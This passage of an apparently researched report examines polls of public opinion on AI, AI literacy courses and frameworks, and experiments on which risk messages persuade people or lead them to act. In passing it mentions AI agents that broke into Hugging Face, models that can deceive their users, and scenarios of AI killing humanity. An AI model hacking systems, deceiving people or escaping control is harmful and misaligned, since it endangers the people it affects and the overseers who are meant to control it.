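Repeated polls disagree about how steady opinion on AI has been since 2023. In Pew's polls, the share of people concerned about AI has stayed between 50% and 52%. The share telling Gallup that AI does "more harm than good" fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39%. On Quinnipiac's version of the question, the share giving that answer rose 11 points in less than a year.

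Some of the disagreement must come from the questions. Pew asks how people feel, Gallup asks what AI does to society, and Quinnipiac asks what it will do to the respondent's own life. Quinnipiac also reports no "equal" answer, so undecided people may lean one way or the other. It seems likely that many people hold several opinions of AI at once (useful for homework, bad for jobs, a bit frightening) and that the question brings one of them to mind. If most people had a single fixed judgment, all three lines should move together. In the spring, 57% of Annenberg's respondents expected AI to be good for medical research, while in the summer 69% expected it to be bad for privacy.

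A total can also stay steady while the groups within it change a lot. Between 2023 and 2026, Pew's figure rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64, and the two changes nearly cancelled out.

Only repeated interviews with the same people can show how many change their minds. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse used such interviews to argue that many Americans answered policy questions more or less at random because they had no opinion. Two polls of different people might not have revealed this, since the totals could have stayed the same while individual answers changed.

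Annenberg's panel is the best evidence of this kind for AI. The correlation between people's answers in the two waves would be 1 if everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, and about 0 if they answered at random. It was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.66 for how often people use AI. Since people's opinions were nearly as stable as their reports of their own behavior, they were not making them up when asked. The 0.64 slightly overstates the stability of opinion, because it covers only 1,089 of the 1,241 people, and most of those missing were presumably not sure what they thought.

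The correlation for local data centers was lower, at 0.55, and strong opposition grew from 31% to 44%. People changed their minds in a consistent direction during a loud public debate, which looks more like learning or persuasion than guessing. They could presumably change back if the debate went the other way.

Opinions about particular laws are much weaker. In the German survey, 77% had never heard of the EU's AI regulation, yet only 8% answered "don't know" when asked whether it was appropriate, so more than two-thirds of the sample judged a law that was new to them. Nearly half of all respondents called it appropriate, but EU policymakers would be wrong to treat that as an endorsement.

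Americans can also be inconsistent. In the Fox News poll, women and younger voters leaned toward letting the technology industry monitor its own creations rather than having Congress do it. This is hard to reconcile with the 74% who distrust the leaders of AI companies, unless people trust Congress even less.

### What would count as a settled view

The general wish for safer and slower AI appears in polls with different sponsors, in both American parties and in most of the seven countries, and it persists when questions mention slower development or China. Individuals' underlying judgments of AI are also fairly stable over four months. Support for any particular rule has held up in far fewer tests, and support for SB 1047 did not hold up in the simplest one, when the bill's opponents described it.

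A stricter test would be to ask the same few thousand people several times over a year about one specific rule, such as independent testing of frontier AI before release. The question should offer "not sure" as a respectable answer. Pollsters would describe the rule in its supporters' words to half the sample and in its opponents' words to the other half, and would later tell some people that their own party's leaders oppose it. If most of the rule's initial supporters still backed it at the end and could say roughly what it does, a lawmaker would have good reason to believe them. If support changed with the description or the party leaders' position, the polls would show only that people like the idea of safety.

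Annenberg could start to measure how firm individual views are with data it already has. It asked the same people twice whether the government has done too little to regulate AI, and the share who said so barely changed, from 65% to 68%. Its report shows how stable individual answers were on four other questions, but not on that one.

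## Courses, books, films and campaigns meant to teach the public about AI

Governments and universities mostly teach people how AI works and how to use it sensibly, while campaigners mostly teach what the most advanced systems might do. Both have reached large audiences but have rarely checked what people learned or whether anyone later acted on it. The plan for voter-led policy depends on education changing people's views, and most educators have assumed that it does.

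### A free course from Finland

The best-known public course is Elements of AI, which the University of Helsinki and the Finnish company Reaktor launched in 2018. More than two million people from over 170 countries have registered, according to Aschemann's *Open Online Course Elements of AI*. A quarter of the participants are over 45. The course is free, requires no programming or advanced mathematics, and takes 30 to 60 hours. Most of its six chapters explain what AI is, how machine learning works and where companies already use it.

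Public and private money pays for Elements of AI, and governments had economic reasons to support it. Finland adopted an AI strategy in 2017 to stay competitive as China and the United States pulled ahead, and other countries backed the course to gain an advantage themselves. According to its website, the course originally aimed to help people be "empowered, not threatened" by AI. A course with that aim can cover serious risks, but it probably won't spend much time on any that should make people feel threatened.

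Far fewer people finish the course than register for it. In 2021, The Nomad Today reported that 15.9% of those who enrolled had completed it. If that rate still holds, two million registrations would mean about 320,000 completions. Around 2% of Finns had finished the course by 2021, which is a large share for a course this long but a small part of the electorate.

Other providers also advertise their completion rates. SMU's *Ethics-focused AI literacy course beats national completion rates* reports a 75% rate among more than 2,000 students and staff who took a short course at the University of North Texas. A high rate suggests that people found the course manageable and worth their time, but they may still have misunderstood the material or later forgotten it.

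### One course that measured its effect

*Educating the Public in Artificial Intelligence*, by Kasinidou, Kleanthous and other researchers in Cyprus, describes a free online course for adults that ran from April to June 2025, and the researchers measured what happened to their students. Participants watched short lectures, joined a weekly live session and kept a log of the AI they came across in daily life. They learned seven requirements for trustworthy AI and used them to judge apps on their own phones and computers. The course also covered the EU AI Act, biased data, facial recognition and privacy. None of its eight units was about losing control of advanced AI.

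Before and after the course, participants rated their AI literacy and their attitudes toward AI on scales from 1 to 5. Their ratings rose significantly for awareness, use and evaluation of AI, but the researchers do not list a significant gain in ethics, the fourth part of the literacy scale. Positive attitudes rose from 3.79 to 3.87, while negative attitudes hardly changed.

The course therefore seems to have made people slightly keener on AI without removing their doubts. The evidence is weak because there was no comparison group and people are poor judges of how much they know. Of the 343 who registered, only the 169 who finished answered the second survey, so the results leave out anyone who quit because they became alarmed or bored. Still, the findings resemble those of Meta's forum, where discussion also made many participants warmer toward AI, and they give campaigners little reason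 to expect a general course to alarm people.

### What schools plan to teach

On June 18, 2026, the European Commission and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, presented a framework for teaching AI literacy in primary and secondary schools. The European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* says that 68% of teenagers already use AI, while many school systems have not agreed on what to teach them about it. Countries can adapt the framework or ignore it.

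The full text of the OECD and European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026) lists 19 competences under four headings: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. On a generous count, seven concern effects on other people or society, such as bias, energy use, copyright and how recommendations narrow what people see. The other 12 are about understanding, using, checking or building AI systems. None of the 19 mentions catastrophic risk or loss of control.

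Some classroom activities come close to current politics. Older pupils might research how data centers affect different communities and identify policies for responsible development, or discuss how social media recommendations could influence voting. In another exercise, pupils watch videos of self-driving cars and discuss when a person should override the machine. The exercise assumes that a person could override it, an assumption that people worried about superintelligence reject.

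The framework also asks teachers to correct phrases such as "AI thinks" and "AI understands". Pupils learn that AI is a tool that produces output from patterns in data, without real understanding. This is a sensible precaution against trusting a chatbot like a friend. But pupils who have learned that AI only does what people program it to do may not believe later warnings that a model can deceive its users. This possibility also surprised British members of parliament when ControlAI briefed them.

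US President Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI education in April 2025. It created a White House task force and a national student competition, the Presidential AI Challenge, and directed agencies to support AI training for teachers. Dozens of companies, including Google and Microsoft, later pledged materials and training for schools. The order's main purposes are economic. It aims to prepare young people for work with AI and keep the country ahead in the technology. Students can do well in the competition by using AI to solve a local problem, without considering whether the most powerful models should be limited.

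### A test for teenagers in 2029

PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, will include media and AI literacy in 2029, which may give schools better evidence of what pupils can do. ACER, the Australian research organization that will run PISA that year, expects more than 90 countries and economies to take part, although some countries have skipped earlier PISA tests of new subjects.

A draft by Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating an Evolving Digital World*, explains what the test would cover. Students would work in a simulated browser with a search engine and a chat tool, and might have to decide whether a news story is credible. According to the draft, they should ask who made a message, whether an algorithm chose it for them, and who profits from it, including AI companies. Its discussion of risks covers scams, deepfakes, election manipulation and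 the growing power of the companies that run media platforms and AI systems, but not loss of control over AI.

The test would be better than counting registrations, since students have to complete tasks that others can mark. It would also reach future voters, because a 15-year-old who takes it in 2029 can vote in 2032. But a country could score very well and still have citizens who know nothing about the dispute over frontier AI. Vargas-Madriz and his colleagues are mainly trying to find out whether teenagers can cope with unreliable information online, which is a reasonable aim.

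### The EU's duty to train staff

The EU AI Act is the most prominent law to require AI literacy, though the requirement applies to workplaces. As worded in 2024, the European Union's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024) required organizations that supply AI or use it professionally to do their best to ensure a "sufficient level" of literacy among staff. An accompanying passage lists "democratic control" as one purpose of AI literacy. 9am.works, a site for freelancers, notes that the Act's definition of AI literacy includes awareness of AI's risks and the harm it can cause, and says the rule also covers a freelancer who drafts a proposal with an AI assistant.

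The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened the duty in July 2026. Employers must now "take measures to support the development" of AI literacy, but are explicitly not required to guarantee any particular level. The stated reasons are that a strict duty did not suit every organization and burdened smaller firms most. The European Commission and national governments must also help, for instance by publishing practical examples of how to comply.

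A bank can satisfy this rule by teaching its staff to check a chatbot's answers and keep customer data private. This training is useful, and some of it may carry over to how those employees think as citizens. But the rule provides no training for retired people, students or anyone else who does not use AI for work. The revised text also removes the only phrase that might have led employers to check whether their training worked.

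### Letters, a scenario, a book and a film

Campaigners have covered AI risk, which schools leave out. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company stopped. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. It asked for no particular policy, which made it easier for the heads of AI companies to sign. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence again made a demand, this time for a ban rather than a six-month pause.

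Open letters are an effective way to tell people that experts are worried about AI, and Alfour of ControlAI thinks most people need little more than that. But the letters explain the reasons for the worry poorly. Readers of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement learn that its signatories are concerned about extinction, but not how an AI system could cause it.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story about a fictional company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. Readers can choose between two endings. In one, the company keeps racing against China and its AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, people slow down in time, though a small group ends up with enormous power. The authors also published the forecasts behind the story and offered prizes for rival scenarios. The dates make the story easy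 to remember and check, so some readers will dismiss the whole argument if events happen later than predicted.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. It became a New York Times bestseller, so their argument reached well beyond people who already read about AI safety online. *The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary, is more exploratory. Co-director Daniel Roher, who was about to become a father, interviews people who expect catastrophe, people who expect abundance and the heads of several AI companies. The film presents more views than the book, but in far less depth.

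Campaigners also use online video, where many younger people get their news. Between December 2024 and January 2026, ControlAI worked with online creators on 14 videos about superintelligence. The creators' channels have more than 20 million subscribers in total, but this does not show how many people watched. Many subscribers will have skipped the videos, some subscribe to more than one of the channels, and some viewers will not have been subscribers. The number of people who watched to the end would be much more informative.

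### Telling education from advocacy

Many of these works are trying to persuade people, which is perfectly legitimate. But a school or a public broadcaster needs some way to tell teaching from campaigning, and so does a voter who wonders how far to trust a video. Two questions do most of the work:

1. Does the material give the best evidence against its own conclusion, in terms that its opponents would accept?
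2. Could someone learn the material well and still disagree with the people who made it, without having missed the point?

Material is education if the answer to both questions is yes, and advocacy if both answers are no. The distinction doesn't depend on accuracy, since advocates and teachers can each be right or wrong. It also doesn't depend on openness about aims. A campaigner who says plainly that the goal is a ban answers the complaint about hidden motives in DeepLearning.AI's letter, but the campaign is still advocacy.

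Most chapters of Elements of AI cover topics that don't require taking a side, such as how a neural network works. The exception is the last chapter, *Implications*, which has a section on predicting the future, one on AI's effects on society and a summary. In about 2018, the first section, *About predicting the future*, described an AI system that kills everyone to free up resources for making paper clips. It called such scenarios "extremely unlikely" and told students to forget about the Terminator, the killer robot of the 1984 film, which it said distracts from real problems such as nuclear weapons and climate change.

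Their first reason is that AI methods are automated reasoning on data that people supply, so a conscious superintelligence will not appear by accident. They also argue that a system that improved itself would run into harder and harder problems, as human scientists do, and that a machine clever enough to defeat humanity would also understand that nobody wanted the whole planet turned into paper clips.

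The last reason doesn't answer the people who fear superintelligence. They agree that it would know what its makers meant, but worry that it would pursue something else anyway because training had given it other goals. The first reason is weaker than it was, since several companies are now trying to build superintelligence on purpose. The section also calls the idea "naive" and leaves out any researcher who takes the danger seriously. This part of the course therefore fails on the first question. It does better on the second, because the exercise that follows only asks students to search for pictures of AI and say whether they are accurate, so a student who disagreed with the section could still get full marks.

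The authors also warn students to be suspicious of anyone who claims to know AI's future. This is good advice, and it applies to predictions that an outcome is "extremely unlikely" too.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by contrast, is openly a work of advocacy. Its website answers a long list of objections, including one titled *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, with the reply that AI killing everyone is "overwhelmingly more likely". The authors explain that they discuss unlikely scenarios to show why these are unlikely and why most of them would still be disasters, and that the title isn't meant to express complete certainty. They take objections seriously and answer more of them than the Finnish course does, but always to rebut them. In their view, a reader who finished the book and favored building superintelligence would have missed the point.

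A school that wanted to teach the dispute could reasonably assign both texts together. Students would read each side's own arguments and could look for places where one side has misunderstood the other.

### Reach without results

The table compares the efforts that come with some information about reach or results.

| Effort | Reach | Catastrophic AI risk | Learning measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements of AI (Aschemann) | Over 2 million registered | Dismissed in the 2018 text | Online exercises during the course |
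| Cyprus course (Kasinidou and colleagues) | 343 registered, 169 finished | Not a unit | Self-rated literacy and attitudes, before and after |
| School framework (OECD / European Union) | Advice to school systems | Not among the 19 competences | Partly, through PISA 2029 |
| Staff training under the AI Act (European Union) | Organizations that supply AI or use it professionally | Not required | Not required |
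| Creator videos (ControlAI) | 14 videos; channels with over 20 million subscribers | Main subject | None in its published totals |

The evaluation of the course in Cyprus measured attitudes and self-rated literacy, but not what participants went on to do as citizens. ControlAI says that more than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States used its tools to contact lawmakers. It did not test what they understood, and its totals do not show how many came through a video, an advertisement or a friend's recommendation. Some had probably worried about AI for years and were waiting for an easy way to say so.

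Organizations commonly count what their websites record for free, while a follow-up survey costs money and may show disappointing results. Funders could pay for evaluation separately, so that a charity does not have to choose between testing whether its last video worked and making the next one.

### What an adequate evaluation would measure

A good evaluation needs a comparison group, as a deliberative poll does, because opinion on AI is changing anyway. Opposition to data centers rose between Annenberg's two surveys, so a course on data centers run in that period could have appeared to cause the rise. The simplest method is to let people sign up, then randomly choose who starts now and who starts in six months. The evaluators should then count everyone given a place, including those who dropped out, because a course that half the students abandon has helped only half of them.

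The survey should test knowledge with questions that have right answers, including some that don't support the views of whoever made the material. Viewers of a film about extinction could be asked why some researchers think the danger is remote, and students of a course like Elements of AI could be asked why others think it is serious. Someone who can only repeat one side has picked up an opinion rather than an understanding of the debate, and that opinion may not last.

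Surveys need separate questions about people's views on AI and how important the issue is to them. It would help to ask people to rank AI among other issues, and to ask again after six months, when the film's immediate emotional effect has worn off.

Civic action is the hardest outcome to measure because people exaggerate how much of it they do. Evaluators can check some of it against records. American voter files show who voted, though not for whom, and a campaign's own tools log who sent a message. The main obstacle is the sample size needed. Suppose that 2% of people would contact a representative about AI in the next year without a course, and 3% would with one. Researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance.

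A class of 343 is much too small for that, but Elements of AI has many times the number of students needed. Its organizers could give a random half of new students an extra chapter on frontier AI, with the arguments on both sides, and compare the two groups a year later.

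## Which messages change minds and which lead people to act

A message about AI can convince people that a danger is real, win their support for a rule, or get them to act, for example by writing to a lawmaker. Campaigners often assume that a message that does one of these does all three. Few courses or films have evidence of their effects on any of these outcomes, but researchers have tested shorter messages and found that their effects on the three can differ widely.

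Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among those who had not read a message first, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. Across the whole sample, about 43% said they would sign a petition on the subject, but only about 3% did. The survey design made the drop steeper because the polling company did not let the researchers put the link beside the question, so respondents had to finish the survey and then open another website. But real campaigns face similar obstacles, and a campaign that relied on these stated intentions would have overestimated its signatures more than tenfold.

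The survey also included an experiment in which some respondents read a fictional politician's statement that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about AI and automation, and the rest read nothing. The pessimistic statement, which predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers, raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points but had no clear effect on willingness to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements each lowered willingness to sign by about three points.

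About two months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the same people again and found no remaining difference in the policies they wanted. A follow-up of that size could miss a small lasting effect, and the US presidential election took place in between. Still, one short statement about jobs seems to change which policies people say they want for a few weeks at most, without leading them to do more about it.

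### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes the best-documented attempt to change people's beliefs about extinction risk, a book event on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares of MIRI spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, such as that models trained on human writing might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience asked questions at the end.

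Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent if companies continued largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people, 89 answered both times. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

That figure makes the change look larger than it was. People picked one of seven ranges, and the researchers used the middle of each range as its value. The median person was in the 40–60% range before the talk and the 60–80% range after it, and moving up that one range raised the median by 20 points. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. A third of the 89 people moved to a higher range, 7% moved to a lower one, and 61% did not move.

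Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the objections, but two people are far too few to show that.

The study had no comparison group, but this matters less than usual because little else could have changed people's minds in an hour. A more likely problem is that some people gave the answer they thought was expected, although the survey was anonymous. Soares also wrote the book, gave the talk and co-wrote the study. The audience was also unusual. Beforehand, 93% agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. By the end of the evening, 96% agreed. Nobody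 asked the audience to do anything or surveyed them again later, so the study is evidence only about belief.

### Fear, hope and the rule on offer

The message that raises fear of AI the most may not win the most support for regulation. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, participants read a fearful, hopeful or mixed message about extinction risk, while a control group read none. The fearful version raised people's estimate of the danger most. All three versions raised support for regulating AI, but the hopeful one raised it most, partly because it also made people more confident that regulation would work.

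Fear had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development, perhaps because people need a strong reason to accept such a drastic measure. Advocates might therefore do better with hope when calling for safety audits and with fear when calling for companies to stop development.

Focus groups in the summer of 2026 also found that people did not need to fear catastrophe to support rules. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in July and August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. The research firm tried out six measures:

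- government testing of AI systems for risks
- mandatory incident reports from AI labs
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
- tighter export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centers

In the first round, participants supported all six whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. They were less convinced that a catastrophe was plausible. The script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly persuasive, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced them with the story of the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard the story, many were horrified, and talk of a future disaster no longer struck them as scaremongering.

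This is useful evidence for campaigners who rely on executives' warnings, since most Americans distrust those executives. But besides the break-in, Engagious also replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanizing, and the new script admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Different people took part in different weeks, and the published summary doesn't say how many. The Hugging Face story probably helped, but the size of its effect can't be determined from these groups.

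Conservatives were also more willing to accept a specific measure than "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently. None of the six measures would ban superintelligence, so their popularity does not show that worries about jobs and privacy could build support for a ban.

### Picking the best and worst of four

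Critics of extinction messages most often cite the Seismic Foundation's message test. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. They used a best-worst choice test, which market researchers call maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff.

Suppose a question shows four messages, which warn that AI could take people's jobs, harm children, help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, or wipe out humanity. A respondent picks the jobs message as the most compelling and the extinction message as the least. These two choices show how the respondent ranks five of the six possible pairs. The jobs message ranks above the other three, and the children and weapons messages both rank above extinction. Only the order of the children and weapons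 messages remains unknown.

Each respondent answered 15 such questions with four messages drawn at random, so each message came up three or four times per person. In the simplest method of scoring, a message gets

(times chosen best − times chosen worst) ÷ times shown.

A message that people saw 100 times, chose as best 40 times and chose as worst 15 times would score 0.25. A score of zero means people chose a message as best and as worst equally often.

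The method works well for ranking messages because respondents cannot call all of them important. However, it does not measure how effective any message is. One of the four messages in each question will rank highest and another lowest, even if all four motivate the respondent or none does. The test also did not require respondents to act, for example by signing a petition or writing a letter.

Jobs came first, children second and extinction last. This order was fairly consistent across the population. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, although it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. However, three messages are a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One mental health message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt reality, did so badly that without it the theme's average would have risen to about zero. Extinction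 might also have scored higher with better messages.

A message that wins this kind of test also may not lead to political action. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason to contact a politician. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

### What a score of 14 means

Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. It had noticed a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who do anything about it. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors back projects, it promised to test whether messages lead people to take real actions, such as signing a petition. In March 2026, it ran a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults, having published its analysis plan beforehand.

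The trial compared 11 arguments about AI, including surveillance, biased algorithms and lost jobs. In Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026), the lab reports that environmental harm was the strongest predictor of willingness to act and extinction the weakest. On the lab's index, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

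An index of this kind sets the best message at 100 and scores the others relative to it. The extinction message's score of 14 therefore doesn't mean that 14% of its readers took action, just as the environmental argument's 100 doesn't mean that all of its readers did. Only a little over a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. If the index divides each effect by the largest one, a score of 14 would mean an increase of 0.7 percentage points if the environmental argument had raised signing by 5 points, and 2.8 if it had raised signing by 20. A campaign choosing between messages needs to know the percentage that signed after each one, which the index doesn't show.

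The middle of the ranking may also be less certain than it looks. If each participant read one argument, each argument had about 300 readers. When roughly a quarter of people sign, two groups of that size can easily differ by up to seven percentage points by chance. Extinction and environmental harm are probably in the right order because they are so far apart on the index, but neighboring arguments could well switch places in another trial.

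The lab had raised money from funders including the Climate Emergency Fund, which has an obvious interest in a result that favors environmental arguments. Random assignment and a published plan are good protection against bias, but they don't ensure that the lab wrote all 11 arguments equally well.

Social Change Lab and Seismic agree on extinction but not on jobs, which Seismic's respondents put first. They may disagree because British adults differ from Americans, or because people don't always act on the messages they find compelling. Seismic's focus group findings on jobs fit the second explanation.

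The lab also found that anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. This finding is weaker because the trial assigned arguments at random but could not assign emotions. People who were already inclined to protest may get angry more easily. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* describes research on 24,785 Change.org petitions, which found that outrage helped petitions spread on social media but did not always bring in signatures.

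Events outside the laboratory appear to confirm the ranking, although the comparison is unfair to PauseAI. Its London march in February 2026, its largest protest up to then, drew about 300 people by one count, though a volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) recalls marching with thousands. A petition against a single data center in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures, but signing a petition takes far less time than joining a march. The people in Pennsylvania were also trying to stop a building near their homes, which is a much more achievable goal than stopping superintelligence and may explain their numbers as much as the message does.

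### Whether one worry crowds out another

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophic AI risks made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about the harms AI is already causing. In their experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. Participants were more worried about present harms to begin with. The experiments tested a long-standing complaint from researchers who study bias and surveillance that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms.

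This is good evidence that one person can worry about both, but it does not show that a newspaper or a parliament can give both the same attention, because front pages and legislative calendars have limited room. A committee that spends a year on superintelligence may still postpone a bill on hiring software.

Messages about present harms may crowd out fear of extinction. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises advocates to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and to add that it is not aware or conscious as humans are. In interviews and focus groups, participants who had said that AI could one day take over society seemed reassured by the second point. They began to discuss AI as something people control, and examples from policing and healthcare moved the conversation from existential threats to preventing harm.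 FrameWorks, a think tank that advises nonprofits on how to talk about social issues, considers this a success. Its August 2026 toolkit also lists two "unproductive storylines", techno-optimism and the idea of AI as an autonomous force that threatens humanity.

This advice is reasonable for someone who wants action on biased algorithms, but someone who wants rules against loss of control would be teaching people not to worry about it. The definition also leaves the dispute unresolved, since a system can behave in ways its developers did not intend without being conscious. The school framework that tells pupils AI is only a tool may have a similar effect.

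FrameWorks Institute collected its survey data before it made its recommendations. According to its methods supplement, it ran three survey experiments on 7,867 adults between July 2022 and March 2023, so many of them answered before ChatGPT's release or soon after. The largest effects were modest. For instance, a message that AI "echoes" the interests of powerful people raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 6.5% over a control group that read nothing. The surveys included questions about policies and candidates, but all the effects FrameWorks cites to support its advice are on beliefs about AI. Its evidence that fear of a takeover faded comes from conversations with far fewer people, including 36 in the 2023 focus groups.

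### Testing the psychology against nuclear war

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the weakness of extinction messages to the fact that they involve death, exponential growth and an unfamiliar threat, but acknowledge that nobody has directly tested these explanations for AI. Nuclear war offers a rough test. It also threatened to kill nearly everyone, yet fear of it helped produce a mass movement in the 1980s.

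The explanation based on death is the weakest. *The Day After* mobilized the public even though it was about nuclear war. In Seismic's own test, messages about AI and weapons of mass destruction, which also bring death to mind, did moderately well, particularly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

The difficulty of understanding exponential growth is a somewhat better explanation. People can fear a missile without understanding exponential growth, while a story such as *AI 2027* depends on AI improving itself faster and faster. This difficulty could explain why a particular scenario feels unrealistic, but it explains less well why people ignore a plain statement that leading scientists fear extinction, which doesn't involve exponential growth.

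Familiarity fits the nuclear case best, because people still remembered Hiroshima and the Second World War. It also fits the Engagious focus groups, where a real break-in persuaded conservatives whom the company leaders had not. Trippenbach and colleagues also point to internet searches for "AI regulation", which stayed close to zero through the open letters and the Bletchley Park summit, then rose in August 2025 when news broke that a 16-year-old had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot. Searches are a crude measure of public interest, but the difference was large.

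A danger may feel familiar even if it hasn't happened yet. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a message test in which the most compelling story was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. That story was set in the future, while the others came from real news reports. A campaigner could similarly describe what happens to one family when an AI system gets out of control, though it is harder to make a single victim stand out in a scenario where everyone dies.

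Making a danger feel closer may still not be enough to get people to act. In climate research, attempts to make distant harms feel near have had inconsistent effects on behavior. People also need to believe that acting will make a difference. Opponents of nuclear weapons could at least demand that two particular governments stop building bombs.

Page, Ruebeck and Walsh (2023), in *The narrative of policy change*, tested the belief that the government responds to citizens in an experiment with about 6,000 people. Some learned about the Inflation Reduction Act, a large American climate law. Others watched a short fictional story about campaigners, written as a loose backstory to the law. The facts alone barely changed the belief and did not increase climate activism. The story changed the belief about seven times as much, raised the number of people looking for information about climate marches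 by 54%, and increased donations to lobbying groups by 19%.

This may help explain why extinction messages do badly in tests of whether people act. Readers can believe the warning and still see nothing useful to do. If so, an extinction message with a believable next step might do considerably better than those Seismic and Social Change Lab tested. The result also fits the experiment with fearful and hopeful messages, where the hopeful ones worked partly by making regulation seem effective.

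### The reply from those who lead with extinction

Campaigners such as ControlAI and MIRI can accept most of these results and still lead with extinction. Their first argument is that this message has worked on lawmakers in Britain, where ControlAI used it to win public statements of support. A lawmaker in a private briefing has time to ask questions, as the audience at Harvard did. Respondents in Seismic's test saw only a sentence or two, which makes it hard to convey an argument that needs several steps. A national campaign has the same problem, because it mostly gets people's attention for a few seconds.

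They also argue that people who act over a different harm may be satisfied without any limit on superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that a campaign driven by anger over a teenager's suicide could win only age limits or parental controls, and warn that it could also provoke the industry into dismissing AI risk as a moral panic. They hope it will instead lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, which would all be useful against larger dangers.

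None of these studies shows whether concern about one harm carries over to frontier AI. The Engagious groups come closest, because their script began with jobs and children and moved on to catastrophe, and participants in the second round followed the argument to the end. But they were a captive audience for an evening, led by a moderator, while most people who sign a data center petition never hear the part about catastrophe.

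Extinction therefore looks like a poor opening message for a mass campaign, but the case for opening with something else is incomplete. Another message could win twice as many supporters and still be the wrong choice if only a tenth of them cared about frontier AI.

### An experiment that could settle it

In a decisive experiment, researchers would have to give different people different messages and then ask them all to take the same action. Seismic compared messages without asking for action, and Social Change Lab's petition called for AI regulation in general, which someone might support for environmental reasons. The request should be to support a specific rule on the most capable models, such as independent testing before release.

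1. Assign people at random to read about extinction, jobs, children, a local data center, the Hugging Face break-in, or something unrelated to AI. Writers who believe in each message should write it, so that none loses through neglect.
2. Ask how likely people think an AI catastrophe is and whether they support the testing rule.
3. Offer everyone the same short form for writing to their representative about the rule, and count the messages they send.
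4. Repeat the survey and the offer six months later, this time without another message.

The count in the third step matters most. If the data center message produced the most letters about testing frontier models, concern would have carried over to frontier AI, and campaigners could lead with the environment. If it angered many readers but produced few letters, ControlAI's doubts would be justified. Half of each group could also read a paragraph linking their topic to frontier AI, which would show whether readers make the connection themselves or need campaigners to make it for them.

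Such an experiment would be large but practical. If 3% of people would write after one message and 4% after another, researchers would need about 5,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Six groups would need about 32,000 people, and splitting them further would take more. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) describes a larger randomized trial with Extinction Rebellion, which tested social media messages on more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities.

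Ideally, Seismic, Social Change Lab and ControlAI would run the experiment together and agree beforehand on what each result would mean. Each already expects a particular message to win, and an organization whose message lost would find it harder to dismiss a test it had helped design.

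## Whether AI decides how people vote

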